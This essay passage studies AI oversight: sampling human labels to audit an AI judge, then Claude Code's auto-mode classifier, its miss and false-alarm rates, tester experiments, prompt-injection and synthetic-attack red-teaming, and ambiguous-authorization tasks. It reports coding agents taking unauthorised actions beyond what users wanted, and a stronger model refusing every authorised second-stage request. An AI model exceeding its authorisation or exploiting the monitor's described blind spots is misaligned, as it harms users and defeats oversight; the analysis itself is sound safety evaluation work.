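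Suppose a judge takes over the desk's 670 flagged files a week and performs as well as the reviewers, with a detection rate of 90%. Having people read every file cost $13,400 a week. The desk now has people read a random 100, which costs $2,000.

Those 100 files contain about 27 real errors. One week's results give the judge's detection rate to within about 11 percentage points, and ten weeks' results give it to within less than four. If the detection rate fell to 70%, the judge would miss about eight of the 27 errors instead of three, and a CUSUM chart should detect that drop within a few weeks.

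Such a fall would let through 36 more errors a week across all the flagged files, which at $2,000 each would cost $72,000. A year of the human sample costs $104,000, so it pays for itself by shortening one such failure by about ten days. The sample also gives reviewers some practice working without the judge, though 100 files a week among five people may not be enough to maintain their skill.

The sample is harder to justify where errors do little harm or experts are scarce. Unell, Dullerud and colleagues point out in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* that human labels are especially expensive for work such as clinical text, and ask how few are enough to assess a judge. Access to experts may also be a constraint. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on executives' decisions, warns that an organisation gradually loses access to its original experts and that a new group of evaluators would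 produce different numbers. A desk with only a few qualified auditors should train replacements early and have old and new auditors label some of the same files, so that a change of staff isn't mistaken for a change in the judge.

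## A worked case of switching: from human approval to an automated check in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. By default, most new sessions now start in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, decides whether the riskier actions may go ahead. Anthropic has published error figures for both human approval and the classifier.

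In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview that customers on the Team plan could turn on (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on the same plans. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations that use its settings for American health-privacy law. Users can still switch back to manual approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a similar option that OpenAI added to its coding agent, Codex, in April.

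### What the classifier sees and decides

Low-risk actions, such as reading a file in the project, run without a check. For other actions, the classifier reads the user's messages, the commands the agent has issued and the project's standing instructions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, explains why the classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. The explanations could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results could include a web page or file with planted instructions. Without them, though, the classifier lacks some useful context. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. But when Anthropic included the explanations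 and results, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users wanted.

The user's wording can determine whether a destructive action goes ahead. Anthropic's configuration guide gives the example of a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared code repository. "Force-push this branch" authorises it, but "clean up the repo" does not.

The classifier may never approve an action that breaks a hard-deny rule, even if the user explicitly requests it. The built-in rule covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add other hard-deny rules. Hard-deny rules are still instructions to a model, which can refuse a leak only if it recognises it. For a firm guarantee, the guide recommends a separate kind of rule that blocks a command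 before it reaches the classifier.

### The error rates published in March

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it would block an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
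| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Like the claims desk's reviewers, the second stage can only dismiss flags. It removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the miss rate on real actions.

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 200 harmless actions would have a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block if errors were independent. Anthropic therefore has the agent look for a safer route after a block instead of ending the session.

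The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the false alarm rate because it is based on about 9 misses in 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which is another case of selective labels. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

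These rates also come from an older version of the system. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier's rules. Each change requires a new test, which will be harder to build from refusals now that fewer people see the prompts. Anthropic could have people check a random sample of approved actions instead.

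Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article published by Anthropic, reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company and Anthropic customer, included a denial, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is doing useful work. Like an override rate, a denial rate doesn't show how many denials were right. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would include a denial even if each session consisted of only 26 actions, all harmless.

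### When manual approval returns

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Approving the action in the prompt turns auto mode back on. Users can't change either threshold. When Claude Code is running unattended, the action doesn't run and the agent continues with its other work, whereas in March the run would have ended.

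Independent false alarms would rarely trigger this fallback. At a rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions on average to reach twenty blocks, and three blocks in a row would be very unlikely. But real false alarms cluster. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. For example, it may keep treating a company's own server as an outside destination.

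The fallback resembles factory switching rules but responds to different evidence. Under Dodge's plan, full inspection returns when an inspector finds a defect that the process let through. In Claude Code, manual approval returns when the classifier has blocked too many actions, rightly or wrongly. Dangerous actions that it approves don't count toward the fallback. If an update made the classifier too lenient, it would block fewer actions and trigger the fallback less often. The fallback is a way to escalate stuck sessions, and Anthropic needs another alarm to detect a decline in the classifier.

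### How people answered the prompts

By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic concludes that many users were clicking through by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish this, since most prompts are for safe commands.

Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which shows they are willing to say no when they have something substantial to judge. But people reject plans for many reasons, including disliking the proposed design, so the contrast is only suggestive.

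A survey of 203 developers offers some outside support. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked how often developers approved seven kinds of agent action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain secrets. Of all respondents, 64% often did so for at least one kind, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Knowing about the risks didn't appear to help, since the share was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who hadn't. The answers are self-reported, and the researchers did not try to recruit a representative sample.

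Many users had already turned off the prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. For those users, auto mode added a check to sessions that previously had none.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from an experiment with a seeded case. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a special test environment. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

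The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that 800 commands were blocked only by the classifier and 6 only by a tester. The rest of the table can be calculated from these counts.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier approved | 6 | 110 | 116 |
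| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either one could have vetoed a command, the pair would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. Adding the person would have raised detection by 0.6 percentage points. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, people would have to read about 175,000 prompts for each additional dangerous command they caught, which would take more than 240 hours at five seconds a prompt.

The table also suggests that the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it approved. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6, a gap too large to put down to chance. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as dangerous.

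Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is a likely explanation. But the testers who clicked fastest may also have answered the most prompts, and part of the drop would then come from them making up more of the later group. Even the early rate is very low, so showing people fewer prompts would not by itself make them good at catching dangerous commands.

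Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either the people or the classifier in this experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false alarm rate measured in March makes it implausible that the classifier got its score this way, but that figure comes from different actions and an earlier version.

The testers also had less reason to be careful than developers normally have, because the code wasn't theirs and a mistake wouldn't have affected them. A developer might also recognise the name of a live database that meant nothing to a tester. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it benefits when Claude can work for longer without interruption. But even if developers on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 41%, less than half the classifier's rate. The result is therefore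 good evidence that the classifier catches plainly dangerous commands more often than people do when approving commands in the ordinary way. Each tester saw only one such command, so the result can't show how well the most careful people would do. A reviewer who independently caught 90% of the classifier's misses would have raised the pair's detection rate to about 99%.

### Flagged sessions and outside attacks

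Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

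These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they can differ even when serious harm is equally common in both modes. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 auto mode sessions each include 20 with serious harm, and the pipeline flags all of them. If it also flags 297 harmless manual sessions and 813 harmless auto mode sessions, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%. The pipeline could flag more harmless sessions in auto mode if, for instance, blocked attempts also tended to trigger a flag.

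Users also choose their mode according to the work. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer, Chad Kunsman, who switches out of auto mode when a session involves production systems, the live ones customers depend on. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm. But auto mode sessions may run longer, which gives them more time to go wrong. The comparison is consistent with the tester experiment but is much weaker evidence that the classifier reduces harm.

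Two outside organisations tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. One of them, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on further attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result is more convincing because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to the unseen attacks.

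The second test used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This reveals little about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks bypassed, which left auto mode almost nothing to improve.

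### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Auto mode does far worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that it missed 81.0% of unauthorised actions (95% interval 73.8 to 87.4) in 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. They describe these tasks as a different workload from the one behind Anthropic's 17% figure.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) published *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, which ran the same tasks on a newer version. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of projects without saying whose files it may delete. The classifier approved 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%). The two teams counted actions differently, so the fall from 81% to 54% doesn't measure an improvement.

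On these tasks the classifier could hardly tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones. Its rates correspond to a *d′* of about 0.24, compared with 1.05 for the claims desk's less skilled reviewer. The estimate is rough because there were only 24 unauthorised actions. The classifier was also inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions twice, it missed 10 the first time and 16 the second.

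The main difficulty was missing information. Across Claude Code and two competing products, 132 of 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the rules to the requests, Claude Code's classifier missed 8% of the recorded unauthorised actions, down from 67%, and wrongly blocked 2% of authorised ones, down from 42%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, none of them proposed an unauthorised action. The researchers took the added rules from the answer key, so the rules were complete and correct, but users will not always state their rules so fully or accurately.

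Using a stronger model did not remove the need for clear rules. Claude Opus 5.5 missed only one of the 24 unauthorised actions, while the usual model missed 10. But Opus refused all second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, Opus wrongly blocked 134, compared with 23 for the usual model, so the detection rate alone would have favoured the worse checker.

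The tester experiment is also least informative here. A developer knows whose files they meant, even if they never wrote it down, so a prompt that names the files gives them a chance to notice the mistake. The testers didn't have that knowledge, and the dangerous commands in the experiment were unambiguous. Nobody has yet compared the classifier with developers approving ambiguous actions on their own projects. Until someone does, the safest course is to state the limits in the request or in the project's standing instructions.

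### Production changes

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In March it said auto mode could be a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully before approving it.

The cost rule for escalation leads to the same advice. Suppose one production command in 1,000 would cause a $100,000 failure, and the classifier misses 17% of those commands. The expected loss is then $17 per command. An engineer who spends two minutes on each command, at a cost of $2, and catches 80% of what the classifier misses would prevent $13.60 of that loss.

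The saving depends on a careful review. An engineer who caught only 5% of the classifier's misses, as the testers did, would save 85 cents, less than the cost of the two minutes. Claude Code lets users require a prompt for chosen commands while auto mode handles the rest, but a prompt that people approve by habit adds little. At Gusto, Kunsman goes further and verifies each of the agent's actions on production systems by hand.
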